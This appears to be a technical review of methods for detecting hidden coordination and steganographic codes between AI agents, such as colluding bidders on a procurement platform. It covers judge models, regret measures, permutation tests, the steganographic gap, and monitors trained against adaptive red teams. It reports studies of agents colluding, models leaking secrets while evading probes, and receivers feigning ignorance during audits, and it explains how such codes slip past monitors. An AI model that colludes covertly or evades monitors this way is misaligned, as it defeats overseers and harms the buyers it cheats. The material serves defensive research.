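A procurement platform that hosts rival firms' agents has only their bids, a log of who won, and perhaps some tool calls and timings. The easiest way to use these records is to ask a language model whether anything in the bids looks suspicious.

### Asking a model to judge the text

Anwar, Piskorz and colleagues argue in *A Decision-Theoretic Formalisation of Steganography With Applications to LLM Monitoring* that such judges both miss codes and raise false alarms. Text that carries a well-made code can look entirely normal, and strange-looking text can be a harmless by-product of training. They reproduce some reasoning by OpenAI's o3 model with wording so odd that it could be either a code or a meaningless quirk. A judge would need examples known to be honest to learn what honest reasoning looks like, and nobody can identify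 those without a working detector.

A more capable judge would recognise more codes, but two of the three models that Tailor and colleagues tested mostly failed to read a word-length code even when they had the rule. Text judges also failed on a blackjack task that Rose and colleagues used to test activation probes. Judges are more likely to succeed when agents discuss their plans openly, as they might on a channel they believe is private.

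### Comparing what agents write with what they gain

Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Colosseum*, compared a judge's scores with what the agents actually did. Their agents share out work in simulated workplaces, for example by claiming software tickets, scheduling hospital patients or arranging meetings. Each combination of choices has a known score, so the researchers can calculate an agent's *regret*:

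δᵢ = max rᵢ(x′ᵢ, x₋ᵢ) − rᵢ(xᵢ, x₋ᵢ).

Here rᵢ is agent i's reward, xᵢ is its choice, x₋ᵢ is the other agents' choices, and the maximum is over all the choices x′ᵢ it could have made. Regret is the reward an agent missed by not making its best choice. *Coalition advantage* is the average regret of agents outside the coalition minus the average regret of those inside it.

Suppose agents A and B collude while C and D do not. A earns 10 of 10 possible points, B earns 8 of 9, C earns 4 of 9 and D earns 6 of 9. The average regret is 0.5 inside the coalition and 4 outside it, so the coalition advantage is 3.5. The calculation does not use the agents' messages, so a coalition that never sends a suspicious message can still score highly. Two honest agents can also score highly by luck, so the comparison needs control runs.

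In the main experiment, Nakamura and colleagues gave two agents a private channel and compared these runs with control runs in which all the agents shared one public channel. In one condition the instructions didn't mention colluding, and in the other they told the pair to maximise its joint reward. GPT-5.4 read the messages and rated them for collusion from 0 to 5. The table shows how many of the 19 models changed relative to the control runs.

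| Change from the control runs | Private channel only | Private channel and instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Coalition advantage rose | 11 of 19 | 15 of 19 |
| Judge's rating rose by at least one point | 2 of 19 | 15 of 19 |

The judge usually detected when agents had instructions to favour each other, but its ratings did not identify the models whose coalitions gained most. Across the 19 models, the correlation between the change in rating and the change in advantage was −0.14 with the instruction and −0.24 without it. Some agents planned in their messages to collude but then often made ordinary choices, which Nakamura and colleagues call "collusion on paper". The ratings may also partly reflect style. Gemini-2.5-Flash, whose rating did not change without the instruction, wrote tersely, while models with larger increases, such as Claude Sonnet 4.5, were wordier.

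The count in the first column is weak evidence for Nakamura and colleagues' conclusion that most models will collude unprompted when they have a private channel. If the channel made no difference and each model were equally likely to move up or down, 11 or more of the 19 would move up about a third of the time, and 15 or more about 1% of the time. In the sample message from the uninstructed condition, an agent claims a task that suits it and suggests that its partner choose a different one to avoid duplication, which is normal teamwork. The researchers acknowledge that the experiment can't fully separate the effect of secrecy from the effect of an extra channel.

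Regret is a more convincing measure of harm when the agents are instructed to collude. In the hospital simulation, some coalitions included the agent that controlled shared supplies. When these coalitions tried to benefit themselves without reducing the total reward, they usually gained an advantage over the other agents, but overall regret stayed between 0.04 and 0.09, about the same as in honest runs. A manager who checked only the hospital's overall performance would have missed this advantage.

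The method requires the auditor to know who is in the coalition and what every agent would have earned from every alternative. A procurement platform can't see suppliers' costs, so it knows neither. But it knows which messages came before which outcomes and can test whether the two are related.

### Testing whether messages predict outcomes

If a supplier uses its wording to tell its partners who should win, then wording and winner will be related across many auctions. Mutual information measures this relation in bits. Using it doesn't require knowing the code, because any stable link between wording and winner gives a positive value. Ghanem uses it as the main signal of hidden coordination in a larger detector, but has not yet measured the detector's performance.

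The value calculated from real data is positive even when there is no link, because small samples contain accidental patterns. For example, with four suppliers that win equally often and four equally common openings unrelated to the winner, 100 auctions would give about 0.065 bits on average. Detecting a code therefore requires an estimate of how large a value honest agents would produce by chance.

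A *permutation test* answers this by shuffling the data. Suppose that in each of six auctions exactly one of four suppliers opens its bid with the delivery date, and that this supplier wins five times. The monitor shuffles the suppliers' names among the four bids within each auction, leaving the winner's name as it was, and counts the matches again. After a shuffle, the date-first bid carries the winner's name one time in four, so the probability of at least five matches in six is

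6 × (1/4)⁵ × (3/4) + (1/4)⁶ = 19/4,096,

or about 0.46%. Ghanem's version instead reports how many standard deviations the real count is from the shuffled average. Here the average is 1.5 and the standard deviation 1.06, so five matches are 3.3 standard deviations above it. On a normal curve, a result at least that high has a probability of about 0.05%, roughly a tenth of the correct figure. With so few auctions it is safer to count the shuffles directly.

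Without the code, a monitor couldn't single out delivery dates in advance. If it tested 200 features of the wording, on average about one would look this convincing by chance. It could guard against this by choosing a feature on one set of auctions and testing it on another, provided the suppliers kept the same code.

The test also assumes that the names of honest suppliers are interchangeable, but often the names aren't. A supplier with the goods in stock may begin its message with the delivery date because it can deliver quickly, and win the auction for the same reason. Its wording would then predict the winner without any code. The monitor could limit the comparison to auctions in which the same supplier had stock, but suppliers usually keep their stock levels private.

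Colluders can evade the test if they share fresh secret bits that change what each opening means from one auction to the next. The overall link between wording and winner then disappears, as the link between private inputs and messages did in Pandey and colleagues' test. Agents without such bits have to keep their code stable enough for the receiver to use, which gives the monitor time to find it.

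A detector called Audit the Whisper also relies on mutual information and needs only the agents' observable traces. According to Ghanem, it adapts only within a fixed family of codes, and its tests used agents without tools. Good results in that setting would be weak evidence of how well it works on agents that can also signal through the order or timing of their tool calls.

### What one agent's record cannot reveal

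The date-first test examines words, but colluders may coordinate through their prices alone. *Hypothesis Testing Approach to Detecting Collusion in Competitive Environments* (2020) reports that earlier studies of auctions with known collusion found less aggressive bids, higher prices and more correlation between bidders. An auditor can look for low bids or high prices in one firm's record, but needs records from at least two firms to find a correlation.

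Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) prove in *Collusion with Competitive Marginals* that collusion can be undetectable from any single agent's record. They divide a bid into a part that public information explains and a part that it doesn't. Among honest bidders, the unexplained parts are independent. In the collusion they study, these parts are correlated across agents, but each agent's own history has exactly the same distribution as if it were honest. Any test that uses only one agent's history therefore raises an alarm equally often whether the agent is honest or colluding. If its false-alarm rate is 5%, its recall is also 5%, however many rounds it covers.

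The reasoning is the same as for perfect security, with one agent's whole record in place of the message. It also holds for records other than prices. A language model that reads one supplier's bids without comparing them with other suppliers' bids has the same limitation.

Such collusion can be profitable. Suppose two buyers each submit a bid uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, and the higher bidder wins and pays its bid. The seller receives 2/3 on average if the bids are independent but only 1/2 if they are always equal. On a procurement platform, where the lowest bid wins, equal bids would raise the average winning bid from 1/3 to 1/2.

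The seller's loss doesn't always go to the colluders, because bidders outside the group may win more often. In Xu and colleagues' simulations, the colluders gained in every configuration where the outsiders' bids also varied unpredictably. But in an example where an outsider always bid the same high price, the colluders earned less than they would have without colluding.

In a simulated market with eight bidders, two of them colluding, tests of single agents detected the collusion at only about the false-alarm rate, even with 20,000 rounds of data. A test that compared pairs of bidders on the same data eventually detected every case. Single-agent tests can work if the shared influence persists from one round to the next, because each agent's bids then become correlated with its own earlier bids. With moderate persistence, the correlation between an agent's consecutive bids was 0.40.

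Agents' bids can be correlated without an agreement or even a message between them. Xu and colleagues had 20 language models from 19 developers bid in simulated auctions, with three different sets of instructions for each model. After they removed the variation explained by the orders' features, bids from two agents running the same model had an average correlation of 0.053 at a low sampling temperature, which makes the model's word choices less random. The average for agents running different models was 0.0001.

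At one of the five temperatures, bids from agents running the same model had a correlation of 0.053, with a 95% interval of 0.030 to 0.078. At the other four, the interval included zero. The correlation tended to fall as temperature rose, which suggests that more random sampling might make bids more independent. A correlation this small is hard to detect in a single pair of agents. By a standard approximation, a test with 5% false alarms and 80% recall would need about 2,800 shared rounds.

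Honest bidders may also be strongly correlated, which is a larger problem for pairwise tests. Xu and colleagues analysed 77,684 bids from 39 bidders over 24 days of auctions for the right to assemble blocks of transactions on the Ethereum cryptocurrency network. They estimated that a test would need a correlation threshold between 0.50 and 0.81 to flag no more than 5% of the pairs not known to be colluding. With a threshold of 0.50, five colluding bidders could avoid being flagged and still take an estimated 4.6% of the sellers' revenue.

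More data would not lower the threshold. For a fixed set of 55 pairs, the researchers increased the number of rounds about thirtyfold. The 95th percentile of the correlations fell from 0.153 to 0.028 in shuffled data, but only from 0.910 to 0.893 in the real data. With more rounds, a permutation test would have given stronger evidence that the bidders were related, but no better evidence of whether they were colluding.

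Highly correlated bids can have a lawful explanation, such as one company bidding under several names. Five pairs of Ethereum bidders had correlations of up to 0.992 and hardly ever outbid each other for the lead, and each pair belonged to a single operator. A detector designed to catch this kind of collusion would flag those pairs first. The data show how correlated honest bidders can be in a real market, but we can't infer from them how correlated language-model agents would be, because these bidders were not language models.

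Xu and colleagues suggest counting independent decision-makers instead of trying to distinguish collusion from shared ownership. When they grouped 40 bidding names by operator, 23 operators remained, and a standard measure of market concentration rose from 0.066 to 0.228. A procurement platform could similarly require suppliers to declare who runs their agents and which model they use. This would show how many independent bids the platform was receiving, but not whether the independent bidders were exchanging hidden messages.

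### The steganographic gap

A pairwise test can show that two agents' behaviour is related, but honest agents also act on what they tell each other. With a code, the intended receiver can use something in the message that an equally capable outsider can't. Denamganaï made this comparison with an outside reader to look for private conventions in autoencoders. Anwar and colleagues turn it into a general measure they call the *steganographic gap*.

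One test gives the same message to the receiver and to a *sentinel*, a trusted agent of similar ability that doesn't know the code. Both attempt an auditing task with a known correct answer, once with the message and once without it. The auditor chooses a task on which the suspected hidden message would help, such as predicting who will win an auction.

Let X be the information that comes with the task, Y the correct answer and Z the message. Let V be the set of methods an agent can use to turn what it sees into an answer. A utility function u scores each answer, for example 1 if it is correct and 0 otherwise. U_V(Y | X) is the best average score the agent can reach without the message, and U_V(Y | X, Z) is the best it can reach with it. The *generalised V-information* is the improvement:

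I_V(Z → Y | X) = U_V(Y | X, Z) − U_V(Y | X).

It is never negative, because an agent can always ignore the message. Unlike mutual information, it depends on the reader. An encrypted letter contains as much information as the original in the ordinary mathematical sense, but a reader without the key can't use any of it.

If I_rec and I_sen are the improvements for the receiver and the sentinel, the steganographic gap is

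Δ = I_rec − I_sen,

and the normalised gap is

Δ / I_rec = 1 − I_sen / I_rec.

Suppose the receiver and the sentinel must predict which of two suppliers will win, and each is right 50% of the time without the message. With the message, the receiver is right 80% of the time and the sentinel 60%. The message raises the receiver's accuracy by 30 points and the sentinel's by 10, so the gap is 20 points. The normalised gap is 20/30, meaning that the sentinel misses two thirds of the receiver's gain. If the sentinel also reached 80%, the gap would be zero, because the message would be openly informative.

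The gap measures how much a hidden message helps with the task, not how many bits it contains. A single bit can produce a large gap if it decides an auction, while a message irrelevant to the task produces none, however long it is. This partly answers Schroeder de Witt's objection to capacity limits, that a single bit can cause serious harm.

The measure can also expose codes with perfect security, because it doesn't compare coded text with honest text. Suppose the auditing task is to say whether a message is coded, coded and honest messages are equally common, and the receiver always knows the answer. The receiver's accuracy rises from 1/2 to 1, while the best possible sentinel reaches (1 + v)/2. Here v is the measure of difference from Pandey and colleagues' limit on monitors, which is 0 when coded and honest messages have the same distribution and 1 when they never overlap. The normalised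 gap is then 1 − v, so it is largest when statistical tests of the text are useless (v = 0).

### Tests of the gap

Most of Anwar and colleagues' experiments concern a model's written reasoning, so the same model acts as sender and receiver. In the simplest one, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct wrote out its reasoning on three sets of problems. The receiver read the original, while the sentinel read a copy with a varying share of the words in a simple letter-substitution cipher. When the sentinel was also Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, the normalised gap rose smoothly from 0 with no words in cipher to 1 with all of them. This checks that the measure behaves as intended, but the researchers created the gap by giving the two readers different texts.

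A more realistic test used three models trained to track a series of coin flips. One learned to write two codewords in place of "heads" and "tails", another learned four, and the third learned none. With the four-codeword model as receiver, the normalised gap was 0.92 when the no-codeword model was the sentinel, but only 0.29 when the two-codeword model was. With the two-codeword model as receiver and the no-codeword model as sentinel, the gap was 0.70. Two codewords were new to the sentinel in each of the last two pairings, so counting unknown words would not have predicted how much the sentinel could understand.

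When the sentinel had more time to reason, it worked out the codewords more often and the gap shrank. The researchers also trained a paraphraser to make the gap as small as possible without changing the receiver's answers. The paraphraser nearly eliminated the gap, mainly by making the hidden content usable to the sentinel. An operator could therefore use a paraphraser to translate a code as well as destroy it.

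For a defender, the most useful comparison is with a paraphrasing test for codes. Anwar and colleagues describe one that Anthropic has used on its own models. Researchers collect a model's reasoning, have another model paraphrase it, and train one copy of the base model on the originals and another on the paraphrases. If the two copies perform equally well, the reasoning probably didn't depend on a code, provided the paraphraser would have removed one.

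To check that assumption, they trained a model to hide applicants' nationality in summaries of loan applications and to decide on applications from those summaries. Nationality determined the correct decision, so a reader who missed the code could decide correctly only about 70% of the time. The sentinel had learned to decide on applications from ordinary summaries. The table gives accuracy for six codes, two of each kind.

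| Where the code was | Receiver | Sentinel | Receiver after light paraphrasing | Receiver after heavy paraphrasing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formatting | 100%, 100% | 48%, 66% | 100%, 96% | 61%, 74% |
| Wording or grammar | 100%, 100% | 73%, 74% | 84%, 50% | 38%, 52% |
| Meaning | 100%, 100% | 52%, 72% | 100%, 100% | 95%, 100% |

The receiver beat the sentinel by 27 to 52 points on every code. Light paraphrasing fully removed only one of the six codes, and neither paraphraser removed the codes hidden in the meaning of the text. Heavy paraphrasing also damaged the content of about 16% of the sampled summaries, in one case by turning annual expenses into monthly ones. A drop in performance after paraphrasing may therefore come from lost facts, and if performance doesn't drop, the code may have survived.

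The gap in the first row, where the sentinel scored 48%, overstates how much information was hidden. This sentinel had trained on short summaries, and it tended to approve every application when given the long ones that carried the code. When the researchers had it rewrite each summary in its own style first, its accuracy rose to 65%, so about 17 of the original 52 points had come from the unfamiliar style.

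In all of these tests, researchers either planted the codes or trained models to use codewords the researchers had chosen. The tests show that an auditor who asks the right question can use the gap to detect known codes, but they don't show how often an auditor would choose that question without knowing what the agents were hiding.

### Blind spots of the gap

The choice of auditing task can determine the result. Anwar and colleagues tested a cipher that left numbers unchanged. The gap was close to zero when the task was to solve the maths problem, because the sentinel could work from the numbers, but it was much larger when the task was to detect whether the model had mentioned being evaluated in the same reasoning.

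For any finite list of auditing tasks, some hidden message provably gives a gap of zero on every task in the list and a positive gap on a task outside it. The proof uses a message unrelated to any of the answers on the list. Adding tasks can only reduce the number of messages that escape detection, so an auditor should start with the harms it most wants to prevent. On the procurement platform, an auditor that asked only "who will win the next auction?" would miss suppliers that used their code to agree on delivery times.

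A second theorem shows that the test can miss a hidden message if it leaves out information the receiver would have in use. A message may be useful only together with something the receiver will see later, such as that day's auction announcement. The gap is zero if the auditor leaves the announcement out, because the receiver can't use the message without it, and positive if the auditor includes it. Auditors of agents that browse the web or use live tools may be unable to recreate everything the agents would see in use.

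The sentinel also has to match the receiver in ordinary ability. In an example from Anwar and colleagues, an honest message is a noisy measurement of a yes-or-no fact. A receiver that interprets the measurement properly is right 69% of the time, while a sentinel that always gives the same answer is right 50%. This leaves a gap of 19 points even though the message hides nothing. They recommend trying several sentinels, since a gap that remains with highly capable ones is stronger evidence of a code.

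A weak sentinel can produce false negatives as well as false positives. When a smaller model served as sentinel in the cipher experiment, the gap was negative at low levels of encoding. The smaller model did worse without the reasoning, so it had more to gain from the parts it could read. That extra gain can cancel out the loss from the parts it can't read.

A receiver that knows about the audit could also pretend not to understand the message. Anwar and colleagues think this would be hard to do well. An agent that ignored the message completely would look suspicious, so the receiver would have to do about as well as the sentinel. The auditor can make that harder by keeping the sentinel's identity secret or using several sentinels.

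All of this requires the auditor to replay messages to the receiver in a safe setting and score its answers. A company can do that with its own agents, but the procurement platform can't run its suppliers' models. It sees only what a supplier's agent does after reading a message, so it can't compare that with what the agent would have done without the message.

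## Experiments with monitors trained against adversaries that adapt

A procurement platform can run its own agents and tell some of them to collude, even though it can't run its suppliers' models. A monitor can learn from the colluding agents' bids, which are labelled examples of collusion that real auctions rarely provide. Those agents can then look for a code that the monitor misses.

### The training loop

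The practice colluders are a *red team*, the security term for people or programs that attack a system in order to test it. A full training loop has five steps:

1. The red team runs some episodes in which agents use a code, and some honest episodes on the same tasks with the same models.
2. The monitor trains on both sets until it separates them as well as it can.
3. The red team tries changes to its code. It discards any that stop the hidden message from getting through and keeps the one that the monitor scores as least suspicious.
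4. The monitor trains again on the new episodes together with the old ones, and the red team takes another turn.
5. After the last round, the researchers test the monitor on codes that it never met in training.

The honest episodes have to match the coded ones closely because the monitor will learn any difference between them. If instructions to collude make agents write longer bids, a monitor can score well by counting words, and then miss colluders who write briefly. The monitor is also tested on new codes because real colluders have no reason to use the red team's codes.

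Ghanem specifies a loop of this kind for agents that use tools. The red team starts from one of six families of code, based on word choice, sentence structure, choice of content, formatting, timing or tool calls. It changes the code by rewriting the agents' instructions, without retraining their models. It knows how the detector works but not which honest episodes were used to set the alarm threshold. Ghanem would plot the detector's performance after each round and summarise the decline by its *adaptation half-life*, the round at which the AUROC has fallen halfway from its starting value to 0.5 (for example, from 0.9 to 0.7).

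The plan covers procurement auctions, peer review and code review, with up to 16 agents and eight rounds of adaptation. But Ghanem labels all the figures in the results tables as placeholders, so there is no evidence yet of how fast such a detector's performance would decline. The published steps of the loop also change only the red team's code and never retrain the detector. As written, the loop would measure how long a fixed detector keeps working. It would need a retraining step to show whether a monitor can keep up.

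### The game and the best monitor

The loop is a game between two players with opposite aims. Let x be everything the monitor sees in an episode, P(x) its probability when the agents are honest, and Q(x) its probability when they use the code. The monitor outputs s(x), its estimate of the probability that the episode is coded. If half the training episodes are coded, a standard training score is

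V(s, Q) = ½ Σ Q(x) log₂ s(x) + ½ Σ P(x) log₂ [1 − s(x)].

A monitor that is always certain and always right scores 0, and one that always answers "one half" scores −1. The monitor tries to raise the score and the red team tries to lower it, so the red team's problem is

min_Q max_s V(s, Q),

where the minimum covers only codes that deliver some required number of hidden bits. Without that requirement, the red team could win by sending nothing.

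For a fixed code, we can find the best monitor one episode at a time. Each possible x adds ½[Q(x) log₂ s(x) + P(x) log₂(1 − s(x))] to the score. Setting the derivative with respect to s(x) to zero gives Q(x)/s(x) = P(x)/(1 − s(x)), and therefore

s\*(x) = Q(x) / [P(x) + Q(x)].

Now let M be the average of the two distributions, (P + Q)/2. Putting s\* back into the score gives

V(s\*, Q) = JS(P, Q) − 1, where JS(P, Q) = ½ D(P‖M) + ½ D(Q‖M).

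JS, the *Jensen–Shannon divergence*, is 0 when coded and honest episodes have the same distribution and 1 bit when their distributions do not overlap. The best possible score, JS − 1, depends only on this divergence, so a larger model or more training examples can bring a monitor closer to that score but never past it.

Suppose honest suppliers open a bid with the delivery date 20% of the time and colluding suppliers 60% of the time. The best monitor assigns a 75% chance of being coded to a bid that opens with the date, and a 33% chance to any other bid. The divergence is 0.125 bits, so no monitor given only the opening of one bid can score above −0.875.

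The training score is an average over all episodes, and it doesn't determine how a monitor performs at a low false-alarm rate. If colluders instead put a phrase that honest suppliers never use into 23% of their bids, the divergence would be almost the same as with the delivery-date code. But at a 1% false-alarm rate, the best monitor would catch about 24% of the colluders' bids, compared with 3% with the delivery-date code. A red team that judged its codes by the training score would see little difference between the two.

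### What training cannot overcome

The ceiling depends on what the monitor can see of the agents. Giving it more information can't lower the divergence and may raise it a great deal. Ge-Wang, Nagar and Yang tested this in *When Do Covert Channels Emerge?* (ICML 2026), using images passed between agents. They hid data in the compressed form that image generators work with, and a receiver could recover more than 97% of the bits. Monitors that saw only the pixels performed close to chance at detecting the hidden data, while monitors that also had a reference for comparison were nearly perfect.

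The study hid data with a fixed method that needed no training, so it shows how much the information available to a monitor matters, but not how well a monitor performs against an adversary that adapts. The result is also hard to transfer to text because a procurement platform, for example, has no clean original of a supplier's bid to compare with the one it received. The closest equivalent in text is Pandey and colleagues' monitor with access to the selection rule, which also did much better than the generic monitors.

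Ghanem puts a ceiling on any monitor that sees only agents' messages, tool calls and timing. If f is the false-alarm rate and ε is the relative entropy between honest and coded behaviour in nats, then

recall ≤ f + √(ε/2).

At 0.005 nats, recall can exceed the false-alarm rate by at most five percentage points. This bound is easier to calculate than Cachin's but looser. With 0.01 nats and 1% false alarms, it allows a recall of up to 8%, while Cachin's allows about 3%. The limit on recall is lower if the monitor sees only some of the messages. When each message adds to ε independently, a monitor that sees a quarter of them has a quarter of the relative entropy, which halves the maximum margin over the false-alarm rate.

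Ghanem uses this to predict a *detection frontier*, a number of hidden bits per round below which no monitor beats chance and above which detection is feasible. The inequality alone doesn't imply such a sharp boundary, because even slight shifts from the honest distribution add up over many rounds. The boundary is sharp only if the colluders can match that distribution exactly up to some rate, as a perfectly secure code does. For improvised codes, the frontier would depend on how many rounds the monitor can combine.

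Tools give colluders more places to hide bits, so adding them should raise the frontier and narrow the range of rates the monitor can detect. Ghanem also concludes that the range narrows, but describes the frontier as falling, which doesn't fit the definition.

A cryptographically secure code defeats training for a different reason. Computing s\*(x) would take impractically long, even though the divergence may be close to its maximum of 1 bit, where the best monitor would be nearly perfect. A trained monitor and the procedure that trains it are both efficient programs. If training produced a monitor that did noticeably better than guessing, the two together would be an efficient test for the code, which the security proof rules out.

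Even thousands of labelled examples made with the same key don't help, because no efficient program can tell them from honest messages. The monitor would stay at a score of −1 and an AUROC of 0.5 however many rounds it played. An operator who saw this couldn't conclude that the red team had found a secure code, since a monitor that is too small or uses the wrong features would also stall.

### Learned codes before language-model agents

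Abadi and Andersen (2016), in *Learning to Protect Communications with Adversarial Neural Cryptography*, trained two small neural networks, Alice and Bob, to communicate secretly while a third, Eve, learned to eavesdrop. Alice received a random message of 16, 32 or 64 bits and a key of the same length, then sent an encrypted version of the message to Bob, who also had the key. Eve saw only what Alice sent and tried to reconstruct the message. Alice and Bob had to learn their own encryption method. Training alternated between one batch of examples for Alice and Bob and two for Eve.

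Two networks, Alice and Bob, learned to encrypt and decrypt messages, although the eavesdropping network, Eve, could usually still recover slightly more bits than by guessing. Abadi and Andersen write that Alice and Bob may first find a trivial code and then, as Eve begins to break it, move to codes that make better use of the key, until Eve can no longer break them.

Unlike a monitor, Eve only tries to read the message, so Alice isn't penalized for sending something obviously encrypted. The experiment shows that networks can learn secrecy under pressure from an adversary, but it did not test whether they can learn to hide the fact that they are exchanging secret messages.

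Two details of the training carry over to monitors. Abadi and Andersen did not reward Alice and Bob for making Eve as wrong as possible, because an Eve that gets every bit wrong can get every bit right by flipping her answers. They penalised the pair by

(N/2 − Eve's errors)² / (N/2)²,

where N is the length of the message. The penalty is zero when Eve gets half the bits wrong, which is what guessing would achieve. Ghanem's red team, by contrast, picks whichever code the detector scores lowest. That could produce coded episodes that look unusually honest, and the next version of the detector could learn to flag those.

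Once Alice and Bob had settled on a code, Abadi and Andersen trained many new Eves to attack it, because a code that withstands the Eve used in training may fail against another. For the same reason, a trained monitor needs to be tested against new red teams that had no part in its training.

Researchers who hide data in images adopted a similar set-up, with a detector in Eve's place. *Deep Learning in steganography and steganalysis from 2015 to 2018* (2019) explains that researchers simulate the game by letting networks compete because it is difficult to solve mathematically in any realistic form. *Steganography using a 3 player game* (2019) found that two early papers of this kind had not evaluated security correctly.

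### Tests on codes the monitor never saw

Most text detectors have faced easier tests than the last step of the loop. *A Comprehensive Survey on Linguistic Steganography* (Yan, Chu and colleagues, 2026) reviews 60 methods of detecting hidden messages in text. Detectors based on large language models are recent, and the survey lists only five that suit such models. The five detectors that researchers use most often to evaluate new ways of hiding messages date from 2019 and 2020. A hiding method that gets past those detectors might not get past a current language model trained to catch it. The survey lists unrealistic security evaluations among the field's open problems.

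The clearest test on unseen codes comes from a related problem. Some companies let customers fine-tune their models, and a customer could teach a model a cipher and then send it harmful requests that ordinary filters can't read. *Towards Safeguarding LLM Fine-tuning APIs against Cipher Attacks* (2025) trained an activation probe to recognise such requests in versions of Llama 3.1 70B, an open-weight model. The probe's training data included four ciphers, and on three others it identified 96.8%, 99.3% and 99.5% of the harmful requests. A language model told to watch for ciphers caught only 80.7% of the harmful requests in one of those three, a cipher that hides words in lines of poetry.

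The variety of the training data made a large difference. A probe trained only on harmful requests in plain text did poorly on ciphers it hadn't seen. Adding one family of ciphers to the training data improved the probe greatly, and each additional family improved it further. This is good evidence for using a broad red team.

The result is weaker evidence that a monitor could recognise an entirely new kind of code, because the one cipher from an unseen family replaced each letter with a symbol, as did two of the families in the training data. The probe also looked for harmful content, which is similar across ciphers. Messages in which two suppliers' agents agree on whose turn it is to win may not share any such content with the red team's examples. The researchers also did not test the probe against attackers who adapt to it.

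In *STEGOGUARD-LM*, Dimgba and Williams (2026) trained one detector on several codes and reported its results for each. They took 104 honest replies from two small language models and made three coded versions of each. Their detector combined 17 measurements of a text, most based on how predictable the text was to two other language models. A separate scanner checked for invisible characters. They set the threshold for a false-alarm rate of about 1%, and the detector flagged one of the 104 honest replies.

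| Where the code was | Hidden bits | AUROC | Caught at about 1% false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choice of each next word | One per token | 0.986 | 51 of 104 |
| Choice between synonyms | One to four per reply | 0.725 | 1 of 104 |
| Invisible characters | Eight per reply | 1.000 | 104 of 104 |

The detector trained on all three codes, and only the topics of the test replies were new to it, but it still missed nearly every message in the synonym code. Learning several codes at once was probably not the reason, because a detector that Dimgba and Williams trained on synonyms alone reached an AUROC of just 0.738. A few changed words have little effect on measurements of a whole reply. The colluding suppliers' two-bit messages are about the same size.

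The weak detector also undermined a strong defence. When Dimgba and Williams had another model rewrite every reply, 103 of the 104 synonym messages became unreadable. When the model rewrote only the replies that the detector flagged, only one became unreadable. A more sensitive threshold raised the number to 72, but the model also rewrote 35 of the 104 honest replies.

### Tests in which the adversary adapts

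Dimgba and Williams also let an adversary respond over four rounds, using 48 of the replies. After each round, the adversary learned whether the receiver had recovered the whole message. An adversary that never changed its code delivered 10 bits in every round. One that could switch between the next-word code and the synonym code delivered 10 bits in the first round and 19 in each later round.

The gain arose because the defence broke every message in the next-word code, so an adversary that started with that code switched to synonyms. By the last round, the adversary that switched had done better than the fixed one on only six of the 48 replies, and the difference was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. The adversary chose from a list of existing codes, and the detector stayed the same throughout.

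In *Despite Instructions*, the agents worked out their own signals. After each round, they learned only whether the receiver had guessed a secret correctly. Pairs of GPT-5.6 Sol agents reached 98.8% accuracy, compared with 25% by chance. The monitor in this experiment also stayed fixed, and it judged each message without seeing the earlier ones.

An experiment in *Now You (Still) See Me* (Westphal, Douglas and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to testing a monitor and an adversary that both adapt. The researchers trained five open-weight models to leak a 32-bit secret from their instructions through ordinary-looking text. At first, at least one of two types of activation probe detected each model. The researchers then trained the models to evade one type, repeatedly refitting those probes as the models changed. Afterwards, all five models evaded both types of probe, including the type not used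 in the training. They still delivered the complete secret in 58% to 79% of replies, and their average scores on general benchmarks were 1 to 8 points lower than those of the original models.

Westphal and colleagues then recovered detection for all five models by testing them on prompts with a fixed sentence template in which only the topic varied. This left the models less freedom in how they represented the secret internally. The result is encouraging for a defender, who can choose the test after seeing how a model has adapted. However, the models had not been trained against the new test, and might have evaded detection again if they had been.

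The code in the models' text stayed the same throughout this contest, and only the internal representation of the secret changed, so the result doesn't show how well a monitor that reads only text would perform.

| Experiment | What the monitor reads | How the adversary adapts | Whether the monitor retrains |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Towards Safeguarding LLM Fine-tuning APIs against Cipher Attacks* | Activations | It doesn't | No |
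| Dimgba and Williams | Text | Picks from a fixed list of codes | No |
| *Despite Instructions* | Messages, one at a time | Develops signals from feedback | No |
| Westphal and colleagues | Activations | Changes its internal states but not its code | Yes |

No published experiment appears to have measured what happens when language-model agents keep inventing codes and a monitor of their messages keeps retraining in response. We therefore don't know whether such a monitor would detect more of the codes over time, detect fewer, or alternate between the two.

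### Cycling, narrow red teams and drifting false alarms

The monitor and the red team can cycle between the same strategies even in a simple example. Suppose honest suppliers open half their bids with the delivery date, and the monitor scores each supplier on 100 bids. The red team's first code raises that share to 60%, and a monitor that learns to flag high counts reaches an AUROC of about 0.92. The red team then switches to a code that lowers the share to 40%. The same monitor's AUROC falls to about 0.08, because it now scores colluders as less suspicious than honest suppliers. If the monitor trains only on the latest episodes, it learns to flag low counts, and the red team can return to its first code.

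A monitor that flags any count far from 50, in either direction, has an AUROC of about 0.86 against each code. It does slightly worse against each than a monitor specialized for that code would, but the red team gains nothing by switching codes. Keeping old episodes in the training data pushes a monitor towards this kind of compromise. Abadi and Andersen did something similar when they started some of their new Eves from earlier stages of training.

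Game theorists describe the stable outcome as a *mixed equilibrium*, in which each player chooses at random among its options and neither can do better by changing its probabilities. *Steganography and Probabilistic Risk Analysis* (2024) calculates one for a game between a player who hides data in images and a player who tries to detect it. The calculation requires a list of each side's options, but agents that write free text can always invent a code that isn't on the list, so an equilibrium among known codes doesn't guarantee anything about new ones.

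The breadth of the red team is therefore the most important choice in the design. If the red team only changes its wording, the monitor isn't trained to detect codes in timing, and a test on new wordings won't reveal the gap. A better test would hold out a whole family of codes, for example by training on codes in wording and formatting and testing on codes in the order of tool calls. A red team made of copies of one model may also try a narrower range of codes than suppliers using models from several companies.

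Some detectors avoid this problem because they don't learn from examples of codes. The sentinel test in *A Decision-Theoretic Formalisation of Steganography With Applications to LLM Monitoring* is one, but it works only for an auditor that can run the receiving agent.

False alarms can also rise from round to round without anyone noticing. As the red team gets closer to honest behaviour, the monitor has to rely on features that honest agents share. Against the code that opens 60% of bids with the date, the best monitor of single bids gives a bid with that opening a 55% chance of being coded. An operator that raised an alarm above 50% would flag the half of honest bids that also open with the date. The scores also assume that half the episodes are coded, so they greatly overstate the risk where collusion is rare.

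Ghanem's remedy is to set the threshold from honest episodes that the monitor hasn't trained on. The operator has to repeat this after every round of training, because training changes the monitor's scores. The operator also has to collect new honest episodes whenever a supplier updates its model, since the guarantee holds only if the honest episodes used to set the threshold resemble the ones the monitor will judge.

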